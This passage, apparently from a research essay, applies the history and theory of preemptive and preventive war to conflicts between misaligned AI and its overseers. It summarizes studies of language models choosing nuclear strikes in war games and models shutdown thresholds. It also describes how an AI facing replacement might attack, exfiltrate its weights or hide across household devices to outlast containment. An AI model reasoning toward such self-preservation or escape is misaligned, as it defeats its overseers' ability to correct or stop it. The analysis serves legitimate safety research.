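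Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of single decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games that long. But Payne's three models crossed the tactical threshold in 64 to 86 per cent of games. These figures may also include some games with threats but no nuclear strikes, because the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up, in which the models were trying to win a contest against an opponent that had often already escalated.

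### Whether models struck first out of fear

In one scenario about the fear of a first strike, Payne told both sides that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act meant "certain destruction".

Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn, explaining that it would soon be too late to preempt and that its opponent was concealing final preparations. It also noted that the opponent was already using nuclear weapons, so Gemini was trying to prevent a larger attack in a war that had begun. Claude, playing against Gemini, first pulled its forces back. It reasoned that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might cause the war it was trying to prevent. Gemini then de-escalated, and Claude eventually won by gradually increasing pressure.

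Gemini did cite fear of being struck, but Payne had supplied that fear in the prompt. Jensen and colleagues tested a milder version. In some scenarios, they added sentences describing a threat to the country's survival and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of answers choosing nuclear threats or use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Because the threat and the suggestion of a strike appeared together, it's unclear how much each contributed to the effect.

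Many models also strike when they have nothing to fear. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to choose the last move in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons and the enemy could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory. Touchent varied whether the model's side was losing, level or already winning, with 30 runs of each. These are the launch rates for four of the models in English:

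| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus launched only when it would otherwise lose, so it seems to have judged whether the strike was necessary. GPT-5.2 launched every time. The prompt told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and it did not mention any harm to people.

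*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) came closest to testing fear and deadlines in a simple game. In each period, two copies of a model chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played 20 games under each of four conditions, 320 in all. When the models didn't know how long the game would last, 65 per cent of games ended in war, almost always in the first period. Adding a third player raised this to 81 per cent, and allowing public messages lowered it to 42.5 per cent.

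GPT-5 explained one attack by noting that it ruled out the worst result, being attacked while peaceful. Chupilkin classed 28 per cent of the models' private explanations in the basic game as precautionary or preemptive. But a game that stayed peaceful produced 20 explanations, while one with a war in the first period produced only two, so about five-sixths of all the explanations came from games without a war. The 28 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about why models attacked. The payoffs were also those of a prisoner's dilemma, so a model had a reason to attack even if it did not fear being attacked.

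A war game's rules can make early attack attractive in other ways too. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models play 54 matches of a war game, and 85 per cent ended in a nuclear victory. Launches were secret, and a model won immediately if it was the only one to launch. Ricci attributes the pattern mostly to these rules, not to the models failing to understand deterrence.

### How deadlines changed their choices

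In Payne's games without a stated deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large set of tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold because it had done so before.

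All six of GPT-5.2's wins in those 12 games came in games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random, there would have been only a 3 per cent chance of this. But the scenarios also differed in other ways. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers, while those with one included the threatened first strike, a fight for a government's survival and a race in which the loser got nothing. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate these effects, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to the deadline as the cause.

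Even if Payne is right, the deadline worked mainly by making peace a worse option. In the resource race, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and justified using nuclear weapons by saying that the alternative was certain defeat. It expected to lose the dispute, not its weapons, so this was not use-it-or-lose-it pressure.

Chupilkin varied only whether the models knew that every game would last at most ten periods. All 80 games in which they knew this led to war, 60 of them in the first period. Claude Sonnet had not started a war in any of the 20 games it played without knowing the limit, but all 20 of its games with a known limit led to war. The models often gave the standard argument that both sides will attack in the last period because there is no future peace to protect. That leaves nothing to protect in the period before, and so on back to the start.

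This result is good evidence that a deadline alone can change what models do. In the game, however, both players could attack until the end, and neither became stronger by waiting. An AI facing shutdown, by contrast, would lose its ability to act while its overseers kept theirs, and it might have a better chance of succeeding later if it survived.

### Prompts, roles and awareness of being tested

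One explanation for all these results is that the models were completing a story. Payne's two states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and a model trained on Cold War history might continue in that style. Payne replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently given the same descriptions. The prompt therefore didn't determine everything, but because all three models received similar prompts, we can't tell how aggressive they would have been with a different one. In the games about rising powers, Claude justified acting at once by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not return.

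Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Touchent found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, telling it to do all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. When it was told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 per cent. A settled goal should not depend so much on the language a model reasons in. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and the five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts.

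A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently from one that thinks its actions are real. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their decisions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused direct questions about launching nuclear weapons but would choose a move in a game. The models' willingness to launch in a game is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if they controlled real weapons. But a model that suspected a safety test might behave better than it would in ordinary use.

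Results also depend on which options the models are given. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject every listed option, the models did so in 19 per cent of escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. An experiment that lets a threatened model only submit or resist may miss other responses, such as asking to delay the shutdown or trying to bargain.

We can't be sure from the models' explanations what caused their choices. Payne had each model assess the situation and predict its opponent's move before choosing, so at least the assessment wasn't written afterwards to justify the choice. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did nothing about it.

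### A direct test of use-it-or-lose-it pressure

An experiment could give a model one opportunity to escape control in a simulated environment, now or later, and state the odds. The experimenter would vary only the risk of removal while the model waits and its chances of success. If removal is worth nothing to the model, the act-or-wait formula predicts these choices:

| Risk of removal while waiting | Chance of success now | Chance later, if not removed | Value of waiting | Better choice |
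|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 60% | 0.54 | Wait |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.24 | Act |
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 0.24 | Wait |
| 10% | 40% | 40% | 0.36 | Act |

A model that merely dislikes being replaced would act more often whenever the risk of removal was 60 per cent. A model that compares the expected results of acting and waiting would wait in the third case, despite that risk, and act in the fourth, although removal is unlikely. These predictions stay the same if the model places some value on peaceful removal, up to about a quarter of the value it places on complete success.

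To test fear separately, the experimenter could replace Chupilkin's payoffs with those of an assurance game and make the opponent unable to attack in some games, as in the experiments on human subjects where only one player had a working button. If attacks disappeared in those games, that would be evidence that fear had motivated them.

Each case would need many runs, because with only 30, a measured rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points. The experimenter should also repeat the test in several languages, with and without a story, and ask the model to advise another system facing the same odds. If the model advised that system to do what it had done itself, its choices would more likely reflect reasoning about the odds than attachment to its own survival.

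## Preemption, prevention and how often states have struck first

An AI model that attacks in a simulation loses nothing if it misjudges its opponent, but governments have made similar choices with real armies. Very few wars began because one side thought the other was about to attack, while many more began at least partly because one side feared how strong the other would become.

Strategists call the first motive preemption and the second prevention. Levy, in *Preventive War*, separates them by threat, timing and motive. A preemptor does not want a war, but it expects to be attacked very soon, thinks it can no longer avoid fighting, and wants to strike first. A preventer expects its rival to grow stronger and wants to fight now, while its own chances are good, even if the rival has no present plan to attack. It expects that waiting would lead to a worse war, or to demands it will be too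 weak to refuse.

Ellsberg's threshold applies to preemption because it depends on how likely an enemy attack is. The ten-year example, in which people attack an AI before its abilities jump, is prevention.

### Where the line falls in practice

The standard case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in June 1967. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, and Arab leaders were making threats. *Striking First* (Betts, 2003) explains that Israel could not wait behind its borders because an Arab offensive could have cut the country in pieces. Israel also needed all its reservists to match the Arab armies, but could not keep them away from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse. Its mobilized army, like the airborne bombers in Schelling's discussion of alerts, could wait only a limited time. Israel's surprise attack devastated the Arab air forces, and its army then took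 the Sinai peninsula, the Golan Heights and the West Bank.

In October 1973 Israel again expected Egypt and Syria to attack, and it stood to gain militarily by striking first. Both conditions for preemption were therefore present, but Israel let them strike first. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, attributes the decision to political harm that would have outweighed even a considerable military advantage. Israel's leaders were counting on American help and thought they might lose it if they fired first.

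Israel's air strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian nuclear facility in 2007 were preventive, because they were meant to stop two countries without nuclear weapons from getting them. RAND points out that in 1981 Israel thought it had to strike at once or lose its chance. An attack can therefore be urgent without being preemptive, because a government can be in a hurry to stop a threat that is still years away.

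American officials called the 2003 invasion of Iraq preemption. By Levy's definition it was prevention, because Iraq was not about to attack. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, adds that Iraq had no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons at the time, and no programmes to make them.

The US Defense Department has defined preemption much more strictly than Levy does, reserving the word for attacks based on "incontrovertible evidence" that the enemy is about to strike. RAND considers this too narrow, because a government that attacks on strong but incomplete evidence has the same motive as one that has proof.

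### What law and ethics permit

The best-known legal test for preemption comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain. In 1837 British forces from Canada crossed the border and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that self-defence could justify such an attack only if the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers now usually take the *Caroline* standard to require that the threat be imminent and that the force be necessary and proportionate to the threat.

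Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, contrasts Webster with a more permissive lawyer, Elihu Root, who argued in 1914 that a state may act early enough to protect itself. Gray thinks Root in effect permitted preventive war. On the usual reading of international law, a truly preemptive attack can be lawful self-defence, but a preventive one generally cannot.

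In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer proposed a test for threats that fall between these cases. A state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to harm it, is actively preparing to, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. He thought Israel met this test in 1967, although Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, may not have planned to attack. Nasser might have been content to keep the strait closed and his army on the border while Israel exhausted itself by staying mobilized.

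Michael Doyle's book *Striking First* (2008) offers four standards for preventive action:

- **Lethality:** how much harm the threat would do.
- **Likelihood:** how probable it is.
- **Legitimacy:** whether the response is proportionate, necessary and properly deliberated.
- **Legality:** whether the threat arises from unlawful conduct, and how lawful the response would be.

Doyle's first two standards, how many people a threat could kill and how likely it is, can conflict. A 1 per cent chance of ten million deaths and a 50 per cent chance of 200,000 deaths both amount to 100,000 expected deaths, but the evidence for the first threat is far weaker. If expected deaths were the only test, a government could justify almost any attack by imagining a large enough disaster. Doyle's other two standards make that harder.

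Dipert (2021) traces most objections to preventive war to doubts about what an attacker can know. Betts similarly sees no moral difference in principle between preemption and prevention, but a large practical one, because an army massing at the border is better evidence than a forecast about the next decade. If they are right, better evidence could make some preventive attacks acceptable. Gray argues that intelligence only has to be good enough, not perfect as some critics demand, because a government that insisted on certainty could never act.

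Betts also doubts that the law has much effect on these decisions. He knows of no case in which international law stopped a government from fighting a war it considered strategically necessary. The law restrains an AI's overseers even less. The *Caroline* standard protects states, whereas an AI's owner may delete the AI on suspicion or for no reason. Walzer's test could still help an owner who wanted to act fairly, though an AI can hide its intentions much better than an army can hide its tanks.

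### The three preemptive wars

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined wars between states since 1815. He classed a war as preemptive if it began mainly because the attacker expected the other side to attack soon. He found only three: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

The First World War is the most doubtful of Reiter's three preemptive wars. Germany planned to defeat France quickly before Russia could mobilize fully, so its generals had good reason to hurry once the crisis began. But they also had a preventive motive, because they feared that by 1917 they could no longer win a war against Russia and France together. Levy notes that German leaders wanted war in 1914 but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first so that Russia would take the blame. They would probably not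 have waited if going first had been their main concern. RAND also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the great powers were mostly honouring commitments to their allies.

In Korea, China feared that American troops would move against it once they reached its border at the Yalu River. Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. If Walzer was right about Nasser, Israel too may have preempted an attack that was not coming. In the two clearest cases, then, governments acted on fear, but neither case is good evidence that the fear was correct.

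Reiter argues that the number is small because leaders know how dangerous these crises are. They use diplomacy to avoid wars they do not want, and they hesitate to attack first because of the political damage it would do them. RAND adds that governments planning an attack try to hide it, so their victims seldom get a chance to preempt. Even when a government sees preparations, it can rarely tell whether the other side means to attack or is only frightened, which Betts considers the main reason for restraint. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* adopts another explanation, suggested by Fearon's bargaining condition, that the advantage of striking first rarely exceeds the losses from war.

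Several writers think Reiter's result is too reassuring. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist whose objections RAND reports, counts somewhat more preemptive wars than Reiter does and stresses how destructive they were. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon, argues that people forget such wars because they dislike admitting that dictators can be afraid or that democracies plan attacks. Its examples include British talk of "Copenhagening" rival fleets (destroying them in harbour) and Polish and French ideas about attacking Hitler early. These plans were mostly preventive rather than preemptive, and some never led to war, so they do little to change Reiter's count.

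### Why another count found many more

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated that 29 per cent of major wars between states were preemptive or preventive. He used 79 wars from 1816 to 1997, each with more than 1,000 battle casualties, and databases that record which states attacked and which were revisionist, meaning that they wanted to overturn the existing order. He assumed that a status quo state, which does not want to overturn that order, would attack a revisionist one only out of fear.

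| Attacker | Defender | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | Status quo | 53 | No |
| Status quo | Revisionist | 15 | Almost certainly |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Status quo | Status quo | 2 | Probably |

The 15 clear cases make up 19 per cent of the wars, or 33 per cent if the 11 uncertain ones are added. Lindley reached an estimate of 29 per cent by comparing how strong the attackers were. In the clear cases, the attacker had on average 45 per cent of the two sides' combined power, whereas revisionists attacking status quo states had 70 per cent. Lindley took this to mean that fearful states attack because they feel they must, while ambitious ones wait until they are strong. Including the 11 uncertain wars barely raised the 45 per cent average, as one would expect if about eight of them resembled the wars of fear and three the wars of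 ambition. Adding those eight to the 15 clear cases gives 23 wars, or 29 per cent.

Lindley's rule is a rough way to infer motives. It classes the Vietnam War as preemptive or preventive, which he admits many analysts would question. It can also leave out fear. If a government wanted to change borders but also dreaded an attack, and it struck a contented neighbour, the war would count as neither preemptive nor preventive.

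Lindley's figure doesn't contradict Reiter's, because Reiter counted only preemptive wars. Lindley could not separate preemption from prevention because the databases do not record how soon an attacker expected trouble. If all three of Reiter's wars were among Lindley's 23, the other 20 would be preventive. The two lists may not fully overlap, though, since China's intervention in Korea was part of a war that North Korea had started. Even if all three of Reiter's cases are correct, they would make up only about 4 per cent of a list the size of Lindley's.

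The number of preventive wars depends on how important prevention has to be as a motive for a war to count. Gray finds prevention among the causes of nearly every war. Levy can't think of any war that prevention alone was enough to cause, and prefers to treat it as a motive rather than a kind of war. RAND lists eight wars between major powers since 1792 in which at least one side hoped to prevent a decline, including Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941.

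Both counts also leave out strikes that do not lead to a war, such as the raids of 1981 and 2007, which killed too few people to qualify. Any comparison with AI has to allow for this, because shutting down a suspected AI would probably look more like a raid than a war.

### Preventive attacks that governments rejected

The United States had a strong motive for preventive attack twice during the Cold War, first as the Soviet Union developed nuclear weapons and then as China did. In the early 1950s the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, Senator John McClellan and General Orvil Anderson promoted an attack on the Soviet Union, and the Eisenhower administration considered one in its early studies. In the 1960s officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities. Betts writes that these proposals never got very far, although people near the top of the government took them seriously.

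According to the Office of Net Assessment's report, a strong moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly. The diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler also helped. Levy cites Brodie's more practical point that politicians seldom risk everything for a distant, speculative gain. They face the political consequences of a war fought now, while their successors face the consequences of a delay.

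In both cases the danger receded. Stalin died within a few years, and President Nixon's diplomacy turned China into a tacit ally in the early 1970s. Betts concludes that waiting was wise, but the outcome alone is weak evidence for this, because a policy with a 20 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war would still have seemed wise afterwards in four cases out of five. Better evidence is that supporters of an attack thought nobody could deter Stalin or Mao, and both men turned out to be more cautious than that.

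### Why a mistaken attack can be rational

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), explain how a government can reason correctly and still attack a country that is not arming. In their model, the weaker state chooses whether to build a weapon that would shift the balance of power. If its rival could see this choice perfectly, there would be no war, because the weaker state would know that building the weapon would bring an attack and so would not build it. But if the weaker state might be able to arm in secret, its rival has to decide without proof whether to attack.

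Suppose a government would lose 10 by attacking and 40 by letting its rival acquire the weapon. It should attack if it puts the chance that the rival has a secret programme above 10/40, or 25 per cent. It first puts the chance at 50 per cent, and then inspectors who would miss half of all secret programmes find nothing. The chance falls to 0.25/0.75, or 33 per cent. Attacking is still the better choice, even though the rival is twice as likely to have no programme as to have one.

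| Share of secret programmes that inspectors find | Chance of a programme after they find nothing | Attack costs 10 | Attack costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | Attack | Attack |
| 80% | 17% | Wait | Attack |
| 95% | 5% | Wait | Wait |

The last column shows one of Debs and Monteiro's conclusions, that preventive attacks are more likely to fall on innocent targets when they are effective and the attacker would lose little by attacking. A state that would lose less finds an attack worthwhile on weaker suspicion. The threat of attack also discourages rivals from arming, so fewer of the suspects are guilty. My figures hold the initial suspicion fixed, whereas in the full model it depends on what the rival would choose.

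Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The theory shows how the attack could have been rational given the evidence, but it was rational only if American leaders estimated the costs and the danger reasonably. Reiter argues that the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on the invasion would have done more good elsewhere, for instance in securing ports and recovering nuclear material.

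### Whether preventive strikes work

Reiter finds that limited attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical programmes have a poor record. In several cases the attacker misjudged how close the programme was to success. In 1998 the United States fired missiles at a factory in Sudan, although it had little evidence that the factory made chemical weapons. The United States has also underestimated a weapons programme. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency expected the first Soviet bomb no earlier than mid-1951, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

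Reiter disputes the common view that the 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor was the great exception, and that without it Iraq might have had a nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Iraq would have needed to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel, but neither the reactor nor the planned fuel was well suited to producing it. French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt, and France could then have cut off the fuel. Several Iraqi scientists who had worked on the weapons programme later agreed that the reactor would have been of little use.

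The strike may even have made Iraq try harder to build a bomb. Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear scientist from prison to work on one, and increased the programme's staff and funding more than fifteenfold. Iraq also moved the work to secret sites. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies made nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraqi weapons facilities. The attacks generally hit their targets but missed most of the nuclear programme, because the allies did not know where it was.

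This evidence is stronger on the reactor's limits than on Saddam's reasons for expanding the programme. Nobody can know whether Iraq would have expanded it anyway had the reactor survived, so Betts leaves open whether the raid slowed the programme or sped it up. The raid did give other governments a reason to bury and scatter their facilities, which left later attackers with harder targets.

### What the rarity of preemption implies for AI

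Reiter's count gives the share of wars that were preemptive, which differs from the chance that a crisis will end in a preemptive attack. That share depends heavily on how many wars started for other reasons. Estimating the chance would require counting the crises in which a side had a serious first-strike advantage, including all those that ended peacefully. Without such an estimate, the count is weak evidence that frightened states rarely attack each other, or that a frightened AI and its overseers would not.

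Lindley's sources record about 2,300 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force. Most of these probably offered no great advantage to whoever struck first, but nobody knows how many did. The answer makes an enormous difference:

| Crises with a serious first-strike advantage | Share that ended in one of Reiter's three wars |
|---|---|
| 2,300 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 10 | 30% |

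Even if states were known to have been tempted to strike first in exactly 30 crises, three attacks are too few to estimate the rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent. The nuclear record is even shorter. No country has launched a preemptive nuclear attack, but if there have been 20 crises in which a country was tempted to, and the chance of attack in each was 14 per cent, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing no attacks.

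Governments also choose which crises to enter. If they avoid disputes that might tempt someone to strike, as in Trager's model, the crises that do occur are safer than the ones they avoided. AI companies don't avoid such situations, because they replace their models routinely. Suppose 100 capable misaligned models faced replacement, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of attempting a first strike. The chance of at least one attempt would be 63 per cent. A rate that seems negligible in diplomacy could therefore be dangerous when companies replace models repeatedly.

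The relevance of these counts also depends on which kind of war the conflict would resemble. An AI that acts the night before its retraining would be preempting, because it expects its overseers to act very soon. One that acts because it expects better monitoring next year would be starting a preventive war. But a misaligned AI might also attack because it wants resources that people control, even if it has nothing to fear from them. It would then resemble the revisionist states that started 53 of Lindley's 79 wars. Reiter's low count of preemptive wars does not make such an AI less worrying, because ambition has caused far more wars than fear.

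Prevention is the closer precedent for the overseers. Levy thinks preventive attacks are more likely when the shift in power is large, fast and permanent, when it crosses an important threshold, and when the declining side expects its rival to exploit its new strength. People who suspected a rapidly improving AI of being misaligned might believe that all of these conditions held. They would also have a much less destructive option than war, at least while the AI still ran only on their computers.

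### Which restraints would carry over

Governments that strike first risk a reputation for aggression, which can lose them allies or unite other countries against them, so many would rather be seen as the victim. An AI has less reason to care about its reputation. If it permanently ended human control, nobody could punish it, and if it failed, its overseers would probably delete it whatever people thought of its motives. Blame would matter more to an AI that hoped to trade with people or wanted them to treat its successors well. Fear of blame would do little to restrain overseers, since few people would condemn a company for switching off its own software, and people might well condemn it for waiting too long.

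An AI that still depends on people for power and repairs would be in a position partly like Israel's in 1973, when Israel needed American help. If it struck first, it could lose support that it can't replace. This restraint might be stronger than Israel's, because the AI would be attacking its own suppliers, whereas the United States was not a party to the war. The company relies on governments and customers, but they would rarely abandon it for being cautious.

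Governments hesitate to fight because war kills their people and destroys their cities. An AI may not value either, and if it expects to be deleted, it has little to lose by fighting. Its overseers have much more to lose in an open conflict, but they may lose only money if they shut it down before it can resist.

Humans can wait for a conflict with an AI to fade more easily than the AI can. The United States could wait for Stalin to die because it expected to outlast him, but an AI that expects to be retrained next month can't wait for friendlier management. Its overseers can hope for better ways to test and correct AIs, although the AI may become more capable in the meantime.

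Short time horizons could also restrain overseers, perhaps too much. Like the politicians Brodie described, executives who delay a costly shutdown may leave the consequences to their successors. An AI can leave the consequences of delay to its successor only if that successor shares its goals.

Levy gives one reason to doubt that even governments are reliably cautious. People tend to take larger risks when they expect to lose than when they expect to gain, and leaders sometimes gamble to keep what they have. In 1941, Japan's leaders foresaw decline and attacked the far stronger United States. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved somewhat similarly in Touchent's game, where it launched a nuclear strike only when it was losing. It may only have been following the instruction to win, but an AI facing replacement would also be in a losing position.

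## When to shut down a suspected AI

The evidence overseers need depends on whether a shutdown is preemptive or preventive. To preempt an AI that seems about to act against them, they need evidence about its present behaviour, such as an attempt to copy its weights to an outside computer, switch off a monitor or collect passwords that its task doesn't require. For a preventive shutdown, they need evidence that its abilities are outgrowing their means of control. They also need evidence that whatever they run in its place will be safer, because a company that deletes a model for being too capable and trains a similar one a month later has only delayed the danger.

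Anthropic has promoted a largely preemptive standard in a draft bill for the US Congress. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the government could block a model if at least 50 people were at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or if the model might cause at least $1 billion of property damage. Under the test for harm to people, the government could not act on a forecast of what the model will be able to do next year.

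### A rule for shutting down

Let p be the probability that the AI will attack if it keeps running, H the harm an attack would do, s the chance that a shutdown would prevent it, and C the cost of the shutdown. Overseers should shut the AI down when

p × s × H > C, or p > C/(sH).

Suppose an attack would do $50 billion of harm, and deleting the AI would cost $10 billion in lost business and retraining. If deletion would prevent the attack 80 per cent of the time, it is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds 10/(0.8 × 50), or 25 per cent. These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. *Removable Defects* (2026) traces rules of this kind to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970. The best threshold for an alarm is the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a miss, so a greater loss from a miss justifies more false alarms.

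If H is large enough, the rule implies deleting AIs that nobody suspects. With $100 trillion at stake, roughly a year of world output, the threshold in the example falls to about 1 in 8,000. Few people could be that sure that any capable system is safe. But an argument that applies equally to every capable AI is an argument against building them, and deleting one achieves little if the others keep running. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) draws a more modest conclusion from a small probability, arguing that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. That is a reason to prepare, but not yet a reason to shut anything down.

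### False alarms

Suppose 1 in 100 AI systems is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. Of 10,000 systems, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 safe systems. Only 90 of the 585 flagged systems, or about 15 per cent, are dangerous. That is below the 25 per cent threshold, so overseers who deleted every flagged system would lose more than they saved.

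| Share of systems that are dangerous | Chance that a flagged system is dangerous | Chance that a cleared system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |

Nobody knows which row describes advanced AI. Companies also train their models in similar ways, so the models might nearly all be safe or nearly all be dangerous.

A second test with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. A system that failed both would have about a 77 per cent chance of being dangerous, well above the threshold for deletion. But independence is doubtful, because a safe system with an odd habit might fail both tests for the same reason, and a dangerous one that recognized the first test would probably recognize the second.

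Showing that a model is safe enough to release can take far more tests than showing that it is unsafe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and who counts releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. If an unsafe model would show the harmful behaviour in 1 test in 100, the regulator would need at least 915 tests without a failure before releasing it. At 1 in 10,000, the regulator would need 92,097, which is beyond existing practice. An attempt to escape might be rarer still, since a model could wait for a single good opportunity.

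### Why a pause needs less evidence than deletion

Overseers who pause an AI keep its weights and can restart it if the alarm was false. But a pause only postpones an attack, so overseers have to use the time to find out whether the AI is dangerous.

Suppose a two-week pause costs $0.2 billion and is as likely to stop the AI as deletion would be. During the pause, overseers run a second, independent test and delete the AI if it fails. An AI that they have successfully paused can't resist deletion. For a flagged system with a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous, and certain to attack eventually if it is, the expected losses are:

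| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Leave it running | $7.7 billion |
| Delete it at once | $11.5 billion |
| Pause it, test it again and delete it if it fails | $3.9 billion |

Pausing and testing the AI is the best of these choices when the chance that it is dangerous is between about 2.4 and 87 per cent. At 25 per cent, deleting the AI immediately is better than leaving it running but worse than pausing it. Deletion becomes better than a pause only above about 87 per cent.

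Even a reversible stop can do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors for AI models that control robots, where each alarm stops the robot and resets the task. Even if a monitor caught every failure, it would do more harm than good if it also raised false alarms on more than about 3 per cent of one model's successful attempts, or a little over 2 per cent of another's. The actual false alarm rate was about 7 per cent for both models. An attack by an AI would do far more harm than a failed robot task, which would justify more false alarms. But a company that paused an important model every week might soon start ignoring the alarm.

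Overseers can also investigate while the AI keeps running. Pausing it is then worthwhile only if it might attack before the investigation ends. In the example, the chance of an attack in those two weeks has to be above 0.2/(0.8 × 50), or 0.5 per cent. For the flagged system, this means pausing is justified only if a dangerous AI would be at least 3 per cent likely to attack within two weeks. If overseers are confident that it's still too weak to try, they should investigate first. They may also learn more by watching the AI without revealing that they suspect it. If they have just seen it copying its weights, they should pause it.

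### Before and after an AI has spread

As long as an AI runs only on its owner's computers, stopping it causes little disruption and is likely to work. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and that broader measures disrupt more of what people depend on. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, different organizations may have to take several broad measures at once. Whoever gives the order has to know where the agent is running, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls the switch.

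Suppose again that an attack would do $100 trillion of harm. Before the AI spreads, deleting it costs $10 billion and works 80 per cent of the time, so a 1 in 8,000 chance of attack is enough to justify deletion. After it spreads, the best remaining measure might cost $5 trillion and work 10 per cent of the time. The chance of attack would then have to be 50 per cent to justify acting, which is 4,000 times higher. Overseers who wait for better evidence may therefore get it only after the AI has spread, when they need much stronger evidence to act. This is the best argument for preventive shutdown, and it applies most strongly when the AI is about to gain the ability to copy itself.

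*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable AI has begun to operate independently but still depends on computers that people can identify. After this window closes, containing the AI may not eliminate it. The AI might split its weights among thousands of household devices and leave a small program there to monitor the news and reassemble it when reports say that people are lifting the emergency measures. Gruetzemacher therefore separates circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, from measures against a hostile AI, which should stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. Circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm could itself be catastrophic.

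Even an AI in a known building might be hard to stop quickly if its owner refused to shut it down. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut its power. The realistic route is through the courts. Backup generators and batteries are also an obstacle, and in two recent events they kept data centres running after the grid connection was lost. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to do it.

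### Three responses to an AI that has spread

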